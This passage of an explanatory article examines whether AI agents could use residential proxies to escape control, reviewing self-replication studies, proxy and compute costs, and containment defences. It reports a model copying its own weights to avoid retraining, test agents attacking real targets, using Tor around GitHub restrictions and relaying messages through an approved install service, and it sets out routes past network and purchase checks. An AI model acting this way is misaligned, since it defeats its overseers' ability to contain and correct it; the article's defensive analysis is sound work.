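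AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks success on simplified versions of these tasks. Air and colleagues cite a rise from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and add that AISI saw no model spontaneously attempt to copy itself. Some models have tried under special conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had a chance to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

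A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), examined 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "Speculative", because the two studies it found on the subject had opposite findings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it does not include the jump from 6% to 81% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

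Uuk and colleagues also point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. This applies to proxies too, since nobody could ethically let an agent take over thousands of real televisions to find out whether it can. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ability that researchers can test freely.

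According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped self-copying from the abilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards under its safety policy, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category in its own policy, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Cheap addresses, expensive computers

Price would hardly stop an agent from using a residential proxy. Oxylabs advertises prices from $4 per gigabyte. If a text exchange with an AI model takes 10 kilobytes, a gigabyte carries 100,000 exchanges, so one dollar buys 25,000. ProxyBase charges $10 per gigabyte, so a dollar would buy 10,000. Geonode, another company that markets proxies for agents, charges $0.88 per gigabyte, so a dollar would buy about 114,000.

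The model's answers cost far more than sending them through the proxy. Ten kilobytes of English is roughly 2,500 tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 25,000 exchanges of that size would cost about $310, and the proxy would add less than half a percent to that.

Other kinds of traffic use up the money faster. An agent that opened full web pages at two megabytes each would get 125 pages per dollar, and a programming assistant that sent 400 kilobytes of earlier conversation with every request would get 625 requests per dollar. Even so, $100 would pay for 12,500 pages or 62,500 requests.

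A proxy supplies addresses and bandwidth, but not the computing power to run a large model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two high-end chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running the smaller model for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440, so an agent that had to support itself would spend most of its money on computing power.

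A proxy is also a poor way to move a model. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would cost $476 to send at $4 per gigabyte. The transfer would take more than 13 hours through a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

However, an agent doesn't need to run its own model. The program that runs the agent can be small enough for an ordinary computer and send its requests to a commercial model. Household IP addresses might help such an agent open accounts with an AI provider or hide where it is running. But the provider would still receive its prompts and could stop it by closing the account, at least until it found another.

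### Would an agent bother?

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that an agent rarely needs a residential proxy to cause harm. Tor is free, a rented server is cheap, and the network services that GPT-5.6 Sol signed up for were enough for its purposes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run its agents without network restrictions. Given that the safety filters were also off, he found the agents' attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Schneier thinks the agents exploited loopholes in their rules rather than breaking them. An agent that takes whatever route its operators have left open may never look for a household address.

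Anthropic describes four incidents that fit this view. In each, Claude was working in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Claude could reach real systems without disguising its location.

The argument is weaker for tasks on websites that block agents. AISI says its agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Websites can block Tor as easily as data-centre addresses. An agent that needed to open dozens of accounts on a site that blocked both would have the same reason to use a household address as any human customer.

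### Containment before and after an escape

An agent can't use a proxy if it can't reach the gateway. The simplest defence is therefore to block every outgoing connection from the agent's computer except those to approved destinations. This also stops Tor, rented servers and anything else the agent might try. Blocking only known proxy companies would be much weaker, because NetNut alone had about 400 gateways and resellers add more.

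Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It has also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models to run hacking tests without internet access, apart from the connection to the model. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, which failed. It has since added a monitor that can block an attempted breakout before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

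Even a short list of approved destinations can leave an agent a way around the restriction. OpenAI's agents communicated through an internal service that they were allowed to use for installing software. Any approved service that forwards messages or traffic could be used this way, so the operator has to consider what each one can forward, as well as who runs it.

Watching for known anonymity tools has limits, as the AISI incident shows. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Tor's routers are publicly listed, so traffic to them stands out, but a connection to a proxy company's gateway might not have been noticed.

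Once an agent is outside its operator's systems, the IP address in a victim's logs reveals as little about the agent's location as it would about any other proxy customer's. The proxy gateway's records would lead to the operator's account if the operator supplied the proxy, but perhaps only to a cryptocurrency wallet if the agent bought access itself.

The computer running the agent is a better target. If the agent rents it, the hosting company can switch it off and may have payment records. If the agent has broken into it, the owner can disconnect it. But an agent that copies itself has to be stopped on every machine, and it could make many copies before anyone notices. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in their tests, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion.

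Payment and customer checks could be most useful against an agent that tries to buy a proxy for itself. A seller that verified every customer would turn away an agent that had no person's identity to use. Even large companies don't all check every customer. Oxylabs says customers may have to pass a check before they use certain filters, such as the one for the exit node's operating system.

Operators can also control what their agents buy. A low spending limit would do little, since one dollar buys enough traffic for 25,000 exchanges. Requiring a person to approve each new seller would work better, because the agent would have to ask before its first purchase, however small. Neither check affects an agent that breaks into devices instead of buying access. The defences against such an agent are the same as those against human botnet operators.
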